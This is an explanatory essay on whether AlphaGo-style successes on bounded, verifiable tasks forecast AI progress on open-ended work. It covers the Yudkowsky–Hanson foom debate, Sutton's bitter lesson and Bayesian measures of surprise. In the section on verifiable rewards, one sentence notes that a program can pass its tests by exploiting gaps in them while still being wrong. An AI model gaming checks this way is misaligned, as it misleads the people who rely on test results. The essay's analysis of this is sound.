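# Do machine-learning successes on bounded tasks forecast progress on open-ended ones? The dispute over how surprising recent AI progress was

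## Bounded tasks, open-ended tasks and how to measure surprise

Computer programs beat the best human players of chess and Go years before any program could write a passable essay on any subject a user named, or build a working application from a description in plain English. Language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, now do both. People who followed both developments disagree about how they are connected. Some think the game-playing programs were a clear sign of what language models would do. Others think success at a game is weak evidence about anything except games, or that the real sign was the steady improvement of language models as they grew. The dispute matters in practice because today's systems also do best on tasks that a computer can score, and many forecasts depend on whether that success will extend to other tasks.

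A bounded task, such as a game of Go or a contest mathematics problem with a known answer, has fixed rules and an easy, reliable way to score the result. An open-ended task, such as doing research or running a project, leaves its goal, allowed steps or standard of success partly unspecified at the start.

### Go compared with a research paper

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. Both see the whole board, and the rules settle which moves are legal. A bounded task like this can still be large and difficult. *From games to biology and beyond* (Hassabis, 2026) puts the number of possible positions at 10^170. Someone writing a research paper, by contrast, has no list of legal moves. The work includes choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question and recognising that an approach has failed. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*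 (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a program cannot do this work by increasing a fixed score.

Bounded and open-ended tasks differ as sharply in how quickly they give feedback. Every game ends in a result that a program can use at once. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), AlphaZero, a later relative of the Go program AlphaGo, counted a loss at chess as minus one, a draw as zero and a win as plus one. By contrast, researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, by 28 May 2021 waited until 28 September for a decision. It can take years longer to learn whether a finding holds up.

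A computer can also simulate a board game completely. Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, told Quanta Magazine that all the celebrated game results came from "settings where you can perfectly simulate the world". AlphaGo could therefore play hundreds of thousands of practice games against itself. Nobody has a comparable simulator of nature or of a scientific community. Software research is a partial exception because its experiments run on computers, but somebody still has to choose which experiments are worth running.

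Success is also harder to judge on open-ended tasks. Competent people who count a finished Go board reach the same result, but committees that review the same paper often disagree. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) sent a tenth of the 2021 NeurIPS submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on 203 of the 882 papers analyzed, or 23.0%, whereas random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35.1%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. Borderline cases account for part of the disagreement, which falls to 16.0% if one ignores conflicts over papers that a committee had marked as able to go either way. Cortes and Lawrence ran a smaller version of the experiment in 2014 and, in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), traced the inconsistency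 to reviewers' subjective judgments. Because the committees agreed more often than chance, their decisions carry some information about quality, but a program that learned from them would be learning from a very noisy score.

Bounded and open-ended tasks differ in degree. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973) that a problem is well structured to the extent that it has certain features. These include a definite test for any proposed solution, a mechanical way to apply the test, a description of the legal moves, and an accurate model of whatever part of the world the solver acts on. All of these must be available with a practicable amount of computation.

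Simon considered choosing a single chess move well structured when the player used an approximate formula for the strength of a position, but not playing a whole game, because the opponent's replies keep forcing the player to redefine the problem. Designing a house was much less structured, since there is no definite test of a good design and no limit on the materials or forms an architect might consider, unless the architect used a standard plan. Simon also made structure depend on the power of the solver, so a task can become more structured as computers improve or as people find ways to formalise it. He saw no reason to think that ill-structured problems would need new and unknown techniques, which makes him an early optimist in the present dispute.

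A single project can contain both kinds of work. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents (language models equipped with tools and left to pursue a goal) the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the original papers' authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that a machine had written them, but the agents' success at the engineering and failure to produce an acceptable paper roughly fit the distinction between bounded and open-ended tasks.

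### How the programs learn

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives and passes on the result. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce errors in the output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment, contrasts this process with ordinary software engineering, in which people write the instructions by hand.

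In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. It has no worked answers to copy. In self-play, the program practises against copies of itself, which gives it an endless supply of games against an opponent of equal strength. AlphaGo first learned from human games and then improved by self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games.

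Language models begin with pretraining, the first and broadest stage, in which they learn to predict a very large body of text, with no opponent and nothing to win. They learn about grammar, facts, arguments and computer code because this helps them predict the next piece of text. Developers then refine the model, often with reinforcement learning. For a quality such as helpfulness, which no automatic check can grade, they can train a second network, called a reward model, on human preferences and use its scores as the reward.

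Where an automatic check exists, developers can do without the reward model. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method in which a checking function pays a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. *What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the everyday cases: a mathematical answer matches the known result or it does not, and a software patch passes its tests or it does not. Nobody has to show the model a correct path, only to check where it ended up. The quantity that training tries to raise is, in outline,

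average check score − β × (distance from the starting model),

where β is a number that sets how strongly the method discourages the model from drifting away from what it had already learned.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists winning or losing a game as a verifiable reward, alongside mathematics, code and formal proof. In that respect, training recent language models resembles training AlphaGo. But the checks are weaker, because a program can pass its tests by exploiting gaps in them and still be wrong, whereas in Go the entire aim is to win under the rules.

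### From Deep Blue to agents

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, judging positions with a framework that engineers had supplied and the machine had tuned on human games. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih and colleagues joined reinforcement learning to a deep neural network that worked directly on screen images. Their program learned seven Atari video games, three of them at expert level, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) stresses that it went from raw pixels to joystick actions with no hand-crafted features. AlphaGo defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could attempt many tasks from a few examples in its prompt, in 2020, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through intermediate steps before answering, appeared from 2024.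 By 2026 agents were working for hours at a time. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, OpenAI estimated from measurements of its own work that its agents finished 46% of such tasks without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

### Three questions that get run together

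One question is whether anyone foresaw the game results. Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, the laboratory that built AlphaGo, writes that the program's victory at Go came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Dated predictions about Go can confirm or refute that, but they cannot show whether progress on open-ended tasks, such as writing essays or software, was surprising.

Whether the game results were also evidence about language models depends on what the two had in common. Hassabis, writing ten years after the match about his own laboratory's work, describes AlphaGo as the start of the modern era of AI and a sign that its techniques were ready for scientific problems. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted in 2018 that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise, telling Quanta Magazine, "Games are a very, very unusual thing." GPT-3 acquired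 its abilities by predicting text, without self-play, so any link must rest on something broader than the training method, such as the power of large neural networks or the returns to more computing.

The remaining question is whether bounded results today are evidence about open-ended work tomorrow. It has become pressing at METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that progress is fast and getting harder to measure. The update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez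 Naam argues that tests a machine must mark as pass or fail favour clear-cut tasks over messy ones, so rising scores can overstate progress on ordinary work.

Answering one of these questions does not commit anyone to an answer to the others. Someone who was surprised by AlphaGo in 2016 can consistently deny that it had any bearing on language. Even if game results were poor evidence about open-ended tasks in 2016, bounded results might be better evidence now. AlphaGo could only play Go, while the model that solves contest mathematics today is often the same one that drafts reports.

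### Surprisal, likelihood ratios and calibration

"Surprising" can mean that an event was improbable, or that it ought to change one's mind about something else. Two different quantities capture these.

The surprisal of an event, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability an observer gave it in advance. An event given a 50% chance has a surprisal of 1 bit, one given 25% has 2 bits, and one given 1% has about 6.6 bits. Surprisal depends on how the event is described. "A program beats Lee Sedol in March 2016" was less probable in advance than "a program beats a top professional by 2020", so a fair comparison of two people's surprise has to use the same description of the event and probabilities from the same date.

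The likelihood ratio measures evidence. It is the probability of an observation if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, then takes a simple form:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio.

A hypothetical observer gives a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, to the hypothesis that general methods will spread quickly to open-ended work. A program then masters a difficult game. The observer thinks this result had a 10% chance of happening if the hypothesis is true and a 5% chance if it is false, so the odds double to 1 to 2 and the probability of the hypothesis rises from 20% to 33%. Before the program mastered the game, the observer's overall probability for that result was 6% (a fifth of 10% plus four-fifths of 5%), so the surprisal was about 4.1 bits.

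Different probabilities pull the two measures apart:

| Invented result | Probability if hypothesis true | Probability if false | Surprisal | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected and informative | 10% | 5% | 4.1 bits | 2 | 33% |
| Half expected and equally informative | 60% | 30% | 1.5 bits | 2 | 33% |
| Astonishing and uninformative | 1% | 1% | 6.6 bits | 1 | 20% |

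People arguing about AlphaGo most often overlook the last row. Suppose the observer had expected computers to take another decade to beat the best Go players because no company seemed likely to spend heavily on a board game. When a company does, the observer learns a good deal about corporate budgets. If such spending was equally unlikely whether or not general methods were about to spread, the belief about open-ended work should stay at 20%, however surprised the observer is. A likelihood ratio of 1.1 instead of 1 would raise it only to about 22%.

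Repeated successes also need care, because they may not be independent. Three independent results, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would raise the observer's probability from 20% to 67%. But AlphaZero mastered Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) with one method. After the first success, the other two were much more likely under either hypothesis, so they added less evidence.

The difference between two forecasters' surprisals gives a likelihood ratio. If one forecaster gave a 25% chance to an event that happened and another gave it 6.25%, their surprisals are 2 and 4 bits. The 2-bit difference corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of the first forecaster's view of the world, at least as it concerned that event.

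No single event can show whether someone's probabilities are trustworthy in general, since things with a 5% chance do sometimes happen. Judging that takes many forecasts and a check of their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Researchers are not reliably calibrated even about their own work. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that when the NeurIPS organisers asked authors in 2021 how likely their own papers were to be accepted, the median answer was about 70%, while the conference accepted roughly 26%.

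## The view that game-playing programs showed what was coming

The best case for treating game results as a sign of later AI progress starts with AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, nineteen months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and overtook its predecessor within two days. Whether that is evidence about how AI would progress at writing essays or software depends on how the program improved.

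### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a program built around one neural network. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of whether the current player will win.

The program does not simply play the move that the network rates highest. It first runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows one line of play into the future. At every step it picks the move with the highest value of

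Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N).

Here Q is the average evaluation of the positions reached through that move, and P is the probability that the network assigned to the move. N is how often earlier simulations tried the move, the total is how often they tried any move from the same position, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. A promising move that the program has rarely tried gets a large bonus, which shrinks as the program tries the move more often. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for every move on the path that led there. Computer scientists call this procedure Monte Carlo tree search.

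The program then turns the visit counts into improved move probabilities. Suppose the network gives move A a 60% chance of being the right choice and move B only 10%. If simulations through A keep reaching bad positions, the search will try B more often, and B might finish with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, which raises its probability to 75%.

The program plays whole games against itself in this way. For every position it stores the search's probabilities, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce

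(z − v)² − π · log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The squared term shrinks as the network's evaluation, v, gets closer to the actual result. The other term shrinks as the network's own move probabilities, p, get closer to the ones the search arrived at. In the example, training would push the network's probability for B from 10% towards 75%, so that next time it would favour B without any search. The next search starts from these better guesses and can find better moves still, and the cycle repeats. DeepMind tested each updated network in 400 games against the best one so far and adopted it only if it won more than 55% of them.

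The first training run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. AlphaGo Zero passed the version that had beaten Lee Sedol after 36 hours, although that version had trained for several months. After 72 hours DeepMind played the two against each other under the conditions of the 2016 match, and AlphaGo Zero won by 100 games to 0. A second run used a larger network and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues compared the programs on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games:

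| Program | Start of training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion, 2015) | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol, 2016) | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (beat leading professionals 60–0 online, 2017) | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | Random play | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | Random play | 3,055 |

The network alone, without looking ahead, played at about the level of the program that beat the European champion. Adding search raised its rating by more than 2,000 points.

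DeepMind also trained a network of the same design to imitate human players. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within its first 24 hours of training.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had argued since 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly advanced AI would arrive. Yudkowsky expected one system to leap far ahead of everything else within weeks or even hours, an event the two men called "foom". Hanson expected growth that many firms would share, because he thought AI would need a great deal of knowledge about each field and many specialised components. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted the new program as evidence for his side. His argument runs roughly as follows:

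1. AlphaGo Zero used none of the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and it played better than programs that did use it.
2. Its design was simple, and a single laboratory built it without a market of specialised suppliers.
3. Progress was very fast. In about two years Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being far stronger than any human, and the last of them needed only three days of training.
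4. If accumulated knowledge and specialised components were strong barriers to rapid progress, they should have slowed progress in Go.
5. They are therefore probably weak barriers, and rapid gains in many fields at once are more likely than Hanson believed.

Yudkowsky claimed only "an element of evidence". He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself, but answered that people had the same closed system and still took centuries to learn to play it well. He also conceded that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI" and lacks whatever makes humans so adaptable, but he thought this helped his case. If a program without that adaptability could already improve so quickly with so little help, he saw no reason why a more general one should be slow and dependent on outside suppliers.

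Yudkowsky then argued that an opponent would now have to believe that the world outside Go contains many facts that are very hard to discover, even for a program that gets through centuries' worth of human practice in three days. The opponent would also have to believe that people gathered these facts slowly and passed them on through culture, and that an AI could not absorb them quickly, even though people learn them from one another. He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if people rely on it and it is false, and asked everyone to write it down and watch for evidence against it. Hanson replied that one more simple, general tool was little evidence either way, since most real tasks need complex combinations of tools.

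The published results show that human Go knowledge was unnecessary, but they give much weaker support to Yudkowsky's harsher remark that "our accumulated skills are crap". AlphaGo Master used the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept some features that engineers had written by hand. It was 1,119 Elo points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, while AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger. This suggests that most of the improvement came from the new method and that dropping the human knowledge added comparatively little. The comparison is not a clean experiment, however, because Master and Zero may have differed in other ways, such as the length of training.

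Yudkowsky had also told Hanson that a system's basic design, its "architecture", matters a great deal. A test by Silver and colleagues supports him. They trained four networks on the same games to compare two design changes, neither of which involved any knowledge of Go. Switching to a residual network, which has shortcuts between layers, added over 600 Elo points. Merging the separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions into one added around 600 more.

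However, the residual design came from research on image recognition, so DeepMind did not work in isolation, which bears on Yudkowsky's picture of one laboratory pulling far ahead. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of predictions the two men made between 2008 and 2013, judged Hanson clearly right that AI projects would benefit from one another's improvements. It judged Yudkowsky right that Cyc, a long effort to give a computer common sense by typing in facts by hand, was close to hopeless. Hanson had thought it promising. Overall, the review put Hanson slightly ahead.

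### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) extends the argument beyond AlphaGo Zero, drawing on 70 years of research. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought his field kept repeating the same pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps at first. Progress then slows, and eventually a simpler method that uses far more computing power overtakes theirs. Sutton attributed this to the falling price of computing. The available computing power hardly changes during a single project, so expert knowledge looks like the only way to improve. Over a slightly longer period, computing power grows enormously, and the methods that can use it win. He named search and learning as two kinds of method that seem to improve without limit as computing power grows.

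Two of Sutton's four examples are games. Deep Blue beat Kasparov through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess, and Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. The other two are speech recognition and computer vision. In a 1970s competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical methods beat speech systems that relied on knowledge of words, sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton wrote that this led, over decades, to statistics and computation dominating all of natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech.

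The speech example makes Sutton's argument more relevant to language models than Yudkowsky's is. Some of the best evidence in Sutton's essay comes from speech and vision rather than games, so someone who had never heard of AlphaGo could have drawn the same lesson.

Sutton and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what caused progress. Sutton credited computing power, while Yudkowsky, in his debate with Hanson, consistently ranked better algorithms above more computing, and even guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a 2008 desktop computer. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as one of his clearest mistakes, because growth in computing drove so much of the progress after 2012. The two men could therefore reasonably expect different developments to follow from the same Go program.

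Sutton's lesson fits language models only in part. They owe much of their success to a general method and a great deal of computing, as he would have expected. But he ended the essay by calling for agents that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", while language models learn from text that records what people have discovered. The essay also gives no way to tell which field will advance next, or how much computing it will take.

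After GPT-3 appeared, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, commented under Yudkowsky's essay that much of it could apply to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and to GPT-3. GPT-2 had a simple, standard design and used a lot of computing, and it beat many specialised systems without any extra training for their tasks. A year later, the bigger GPT-3 was substantially better. Kokotajlo was less sure that one project had pulled far ahead of the rest. A year after his comment, he estimated that GPT-3 had been one or two years ahead of its competitors, a much smaller lead than foom would require.

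Kokotajlo pointed out a resemblance after the event, which is much easier than predicting it. The resemblance also doesn't extend to what most impressed Yudkowsky about AlphaGo Zero, its success without human examples, since GPT-3 learned from an enormous number of them. How far GPT-3 settles the 2017 debate depends instead on what people could infer from the steady improvement of language models themselves.

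### What DeepMind says it carried forward

In his tenth-anniversary essay of March 2026, Hassabis, the head of the laboratory, describes a series of later systems as direct descendants of AlphaGo. The systems differ considerably in how much they share with it.

AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements written in a formal language, combines a language model with the reinforcement learning and search of AlphaZero. Hassabis calls AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, and like AlphaGo, it learned from a verifiable reward. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

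For other systems the connection is looser. AlphaEvolve, which searches through computer code for more efficient algorithms, found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. A version of DeepMind's general model Gemini reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad using what Hassabis calls "an approach inspired by AlphaGo". He says that the latest Gemini models use "some of the techniques" from the game programs, without saying which or how much they contribute. He links AlphaFold 2, which predicted the shapes of proteins in 2020 and led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, to the game programs mainly on the grounds that Go had shown AI could cope with an enormous number of possibilities.

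The example closest to open-ended work is an "AI co-scientist", in which several agents debate hypotheses. According to Hassabis, it analysed decades of literature and reached the same explanation of antimicrobial resistance that researchers at Imperial College London had spent years developing and testing. This is one favourable case, and the evidence that the explanation was right came from the researchers' experiments.

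Hassabis has an interest in this account. He founded the laboratory, shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, and was writing on the company's website about products it is still developing. His essay also lists successful systems that built on AlphaGo, which doesn't show how many attempts to extend its methods failed. But he acknowledges limits, calling DeepMind's scientific models "highly specialized" and saying that true invention would mean creating a game as deep as Go, not just finding a new strategy within it.

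DeepMind's writing from the time is better evidence of what the company expected. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, named protein folding, reducing energy use and finding new materials as "structured problems" to which similar techniques might apply. Protein folding turned out to be a good choice, since AlphaFold 2 followed three years later. Silver and Hassabis did not mention writing, conversation or general-purpose programming.

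### AlphaGo as a model of learning

Eric Jang, a former Google DeepMind robotics researcher who spent a sabbatical rebuilding AlphaGo, made a more technical case in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang* (2026). He argued that AlphaGo still shows unusually clearly how a system can improve itself. Each round of training teaches the network what a thousand simulations found, so the next thousand start with a stronger network.

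This loop gives a program much more precise feedback than reasoning models usually get in training. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and then receive one mark for its final answer. Simple reinforcement learning then has to determine which tokens helped. AlphaGo's search, by contrast, provides a suggested improvement at every move, even in a game the program loses.

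Jang is most impressed by how much search the network can replace. Nobody could search the whole tree of possible Go games, yet a network of about ten layers can judge a position well in a single pass. He sees the same thing in AlphaFold, where a network replaces a physical simulation that would take far too long to run. On this view, the broader lesson of AlphaGo, which is not specific to board games, is that neural networks can find good approximate answers to problems that look hopeless in the worst case.

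Jang also says the loop needs evaluations anchored in real results, or search will make the program's play worse. For example, a program that always resigns lost games early has few finished games to learn from. It loses the ability to judge late positions, and those errors spread back through the whole search. His remedy is to make the program play some games to the end. That takes little compute in Go, but research offers no final result that is as quick or as clear-cut.

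Jang's own project illustrates the difference. He says that AI coding tools and a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now do what once took DeepMind a team and millions of dollars. He also used AI agents to improve his Go program. According to the podcast, they were good at running experiments and tuning settings but still had trouble choosing the next question and getting out of dead ends. Jang's case therefore supports AlphaGo as a guide to how future systems might learn, but it does not show that today's language models learn that way. Part of the conversation covers why AlphaGo's kind of search has not worked for them.

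### Speed, breadth and dates

Those who treat AlphaGo Zero as a sign of what was coming may mean that it showed how fast AI can learn, how many kinds of task it can learn, or when a particular system will arrive. The program's success supports these claims to very different degrees.

AlphaGo Zero's training is good evidence about speed, but the figure of "three days" needs qualification. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, its 4.9 million games would take roughly twelve years to play one after another. DeepMind fitted them into three days by running many games at once. The finished program played its matches on the four specialised chips that Yudkowsky mentions, but training needed far more. Rapid learning of this kind requires a task that a computer can repeat millions of times in parallel.

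Researchers evidently needed even longer, around 30 years, to take Go programs through the whole human range. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* estimates that programs had passed human beginners by about 1987, though the early data are poor, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017. Yudkowsky's two years cover only the last part of that period. Progress in that part was still remarkably quick, and he admitted that he had lost money betting against it. Anyone who had assumed that AI would always approach and pass expert level gradually had good reason to reconsider.

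Within weeks, the program passed one test of its breadth. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader posting as Zvi argued that the method should work on chess with almost no changes. Another reader, gjm, expected a conventional chess program to beat it on equal hardware, because chess depends more on exact calculation. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero. *Truth From Zero?* (2017) describes it as an algorithm that needs only the rules of a two-player strategy game and "copious hardware" to approach perfect play. After about a day of training, it beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. Zvi had been right about chess, but gjm estimated that AlphaZero had used about 5,000 times as much processing power as Stockfish, so the match did not settle which would win on equal hardware.

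Extending AlphaGo Zero's method from Go to chess is a much smaller step than extending it to essays. Silver and colleagues listed everything about Go that the program was given in advance, including the legal moves in every position, the exact result of each move, a rule for scoring the final board and the board's symmetries. They noted that a different game would need its own equivalents. Chess has close equivalents for most of these, but an open-ended task such as writing an essay does not. They said the method applies most directly to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players see everything.

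AlphaGo Zero's success was strong evidence that self-play would soon master other board games. It was at most weak evidence that programs would soon write good essays. Sutton's wider evidence adds some support for the second prediction, because it suggests that learning with more computing power works across very different fields.

AlphaGo Zero provided almost no evidence about dates. Neither Yudkowsky nor Sutton names a year for any future system in his essay. In the earlier debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky had said of when machine intelligence would arrive, "I don't know which decade and you don't know either". To forecast from AlphaGo Zero that programs would write competent essays by the early 2020s, he would have needed estimates that a Go program could not provide, of how much computing and data language requires and how soon someone would pay for it.

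### What the view said about language before GPT-3

None of the main statements of this view before GPT-3 predicted that a program trained on ordinary text would learn to write, translate and code. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay does not discuss language, and Sutton came no closer than his remark about statistical methods.

An early commenter on Yudkowsky's essay came nearer to what happened, in objecting to the analogy with AlphaGo Zero. The commenter argued that people learn most of what they know from other people and that a general AI would likewise have to learn most things from human testimony, whereas everything a Go player needs is on the board. Language models later learned much as the commenter described.

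Admiration for the game programs could even lead people away from language models. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, Yudkowsky said he expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI as broadly capable as a person, to look more like MuZero than GPT-3, which was then more than a year old. MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns the rules for itself, had a way of scaling with more computing power, and he said GPT-3 did not. He probably meant that a game program plays better if it searches longer before each move, while GPT-3 had no comparable way to use extra time on a hard question. Language models gained one from 2024, with the arrival of reasoning models. Yudkowsky had therefore identified a real limitation, but in 2021 it led him to expect the next advances to come from a different kind of system.

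## The view that mastering a game says little about open-ended work

Robin Hanson replied to Yudkowsky in October 2017 that AlphaGo Zero's developers deserved praise, but that one more success of this kind was hardly evidence about AI that could do most of what people do. Others reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Some thought that a first success is often not followed by further progress, and some pointed to features that make Go unusually easy for a computer to practise. François Chollet, a deep-learning researcher then at Google, argued that skill at a single task is the wrong thing to measure. These objections do not depend on one another, and some have held up better than others.

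### One more tool

Hanson pointed out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people at particular jobs. Computers sort lists far better than anyone can, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, also gives superhuman predictions. None of these tools had brought machines close to human breadth. Hanson saw AlphaGo Zero as a new member of this family and expected researchers to find more. His argument ran roughly as follows:

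1. Programmers solve most real problems with complicated combinations of simple tools.
2. Most of the difficulty lies in managing the complications, so the design of any one tool matters less than the mass of detail around it.
3. A system with abilities as broad as the world economy would probably need a combination of this kind.
4. One new tool therefore does little to show that some team will soon find the last one it needs and outrun everybody else.

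Hanson expected such tools to keep appearing whether or not he was right about AI in general, so he gave this one a likelihood ratio close to 1.

Readers who disagreed with Hanson reasonably replied that AlphaGo Zero had replaced the hand-built detail of earlier game programs rather than adding another tool alongside it. If learning methods kept replacing hand-written detail, a broad system might need far fewer separate parts than Hanson thought. One reader who leaned towards Hanson's side said they would change their mind if long-run data showed AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex, but that a single Go program could not show this.

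Language models have since provided something close to such data. One network, trained mainly to predict text, can write, translate and program, and GPT-3 was largely a bigger GPT-2. This counts heavily against step 3. Hanson had written that the best evidence on the question would be how complex broad systems turned out to be once they existed.

He could answer that the complexity is still there, in the billions of weights that training adjusts. That answer would support the claim that broad ability requires a great deal of detail, but not his expectation that people would have to assemble it. Because he expected that work to be slow, he doubted that one team could suddenly pull ahead.

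His doubt about one team pulling ahead has nevertheless fared well, since several companies have built language models of similar ability.

Hanson based his most pessimistic claim, that human-level AI might take centuries, on a separate calculation. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he judged in 2012 that his own former field, the use of probability in AI, had covered 5–10% of the distance to human ability in twenty years, without speeding up. At that rate, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. Colleagues at a conference roughly agreed, and over the next five years he asked experts in other fields the same question. Melanie Mitchell, who studies how people and machines reason by analogy, said 5%. An expert on robotic grasping said less than 1%. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* calls the exercise small and informal, but by simple extrapolation it also concludes that human-level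 ability across these fields was more than a century away.

The answers about language should have made Hanson more cautious. In 2013 Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way to human level in twenty years, the highest figure in the collection apart from those for fields that had already passed human level. At that rate, reaching human level would have taken about another 80 years, but ChatGPT appeared nine years later. It fell short of people in many ways, but the gap had closed much faster than Cardie's figure implied. All three experts whom Hanson added between July 2015 and July 2016, including Henry Kautz on language, also reported that progress had recently accelerated. A larger and more systematic survey that used the same kind of question produced much shorter estimates.

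Averaging across fields also hid an assumption that each field has to progress on its own, so that advances in language do nothing for vision, planning or programming. That assumption failed with language models, which applied one set of methods to many fields at once.

Hanson had not changed his mind by September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he put human-level AI at least a century away. He accepted that AlphaGo was an unusually large jump, but thought computing had produced comparable jumps throughout the previous 70 years. Every AI boom, he said, had rested on demonstrations that amazed people at the time. This is a fair reason to be wary of demonstrations, but it is weaker support for his conclusion that the current boom was like the earlier ones, because a demonstration can look about as impressive whether or not its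 methods will work on other tasks.

### When a first success is not a first step

Hanson also recalled in 2019 that people in the 1960s expected a machine that could play chess to be able to do anything, since chess seemed to require intelligence. Deep Blue later beat the world champion, but its methods were of little use for most other things.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, called this kind of reasoning the "first-step fallacy". The fallacy is to assume that today's programs are on a continuous path to human-level intelligence, so that every improvement counts as progress towards it. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey is higher than before, but climbing better will take it only to the top of the tree, and reaching the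 Moon requires something different.

Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She blamed AI's repeated cycles of excitement and disappointment on four fallacies, the first of which is to treat success on narrow tasks as progress towards general AI. She noted that people had described Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering program Watson and GPT-3 as steps towards that goal. In her view, the recurring obstacle was common sense, the large body of everyday knowledge that people use without noticing.

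In 2011 IBM's Watson beat Ken Jennings, a champion of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, at a game full of wordplay. It seemed ready for many kinds of clerical work, and IBM developed a version to recommend cancer treatments. In 2018 Quanta Magazine reported that this work was proving difficult. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who had collaborated with the Watson team, told the magazine that the quiz questions needed little common sense and that understanding a medical article was much harder.

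Showing that a successful system's design won't lead to a goal gives no reason to think the goal is far away, since other researchers may be much closer with a different approach. The argument was right that Watson's design would not lead to a program that could discuss a medical article, but other researchers built such programs within a few years using language models.

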